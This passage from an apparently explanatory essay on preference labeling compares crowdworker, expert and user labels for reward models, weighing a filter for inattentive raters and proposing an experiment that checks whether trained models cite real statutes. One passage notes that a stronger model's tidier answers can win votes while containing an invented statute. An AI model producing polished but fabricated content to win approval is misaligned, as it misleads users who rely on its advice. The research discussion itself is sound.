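| 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 0.6 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| 0.8 | 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.82 |

Dropping the less careful half helps only if their attentiveness is below about 0.41. Above that, the company loses more information than it gains. Weighting is never worse than the other two choices if the company knows the weights.

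The check also measures only attention. If the stronger model writes tidier answers, a user who votes for the tidier answer without checking facts will look attentive. Filtering would keep this user and might drop someone who voted against the stronger model's answer after noticing an invented statute in it.

### Comparing the sources directly

None of these experiments trained the same model separately on labels from crowdworkers, experts and users for the same prompts. The eBay study came closest, since customers and bilingual annotators rated some of the same titles, but the researchers trained only on the customers' ratings.

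A researcher could do part of the comparison without collecting new labels, by training one reward model on the crowdworkers' labels in MultiPref and another on the experts'. A third reward model, trained on labels from one crowdworker and one expert per pair of responses, would help show how much of any difference comes from which individuals did the labeling.

To include users, an experiment would have to start from their own questions and have crowdworkers and experts judge the same pairs of responses that the users judged. The final test should not rely on ratings from any of the three groups, since each would tend to favour the model trained on its own preferences. For questions like the tenant's, the researchers could check whether the trained models cite real statutes, and ask the users some weeks later whether the advice worked.
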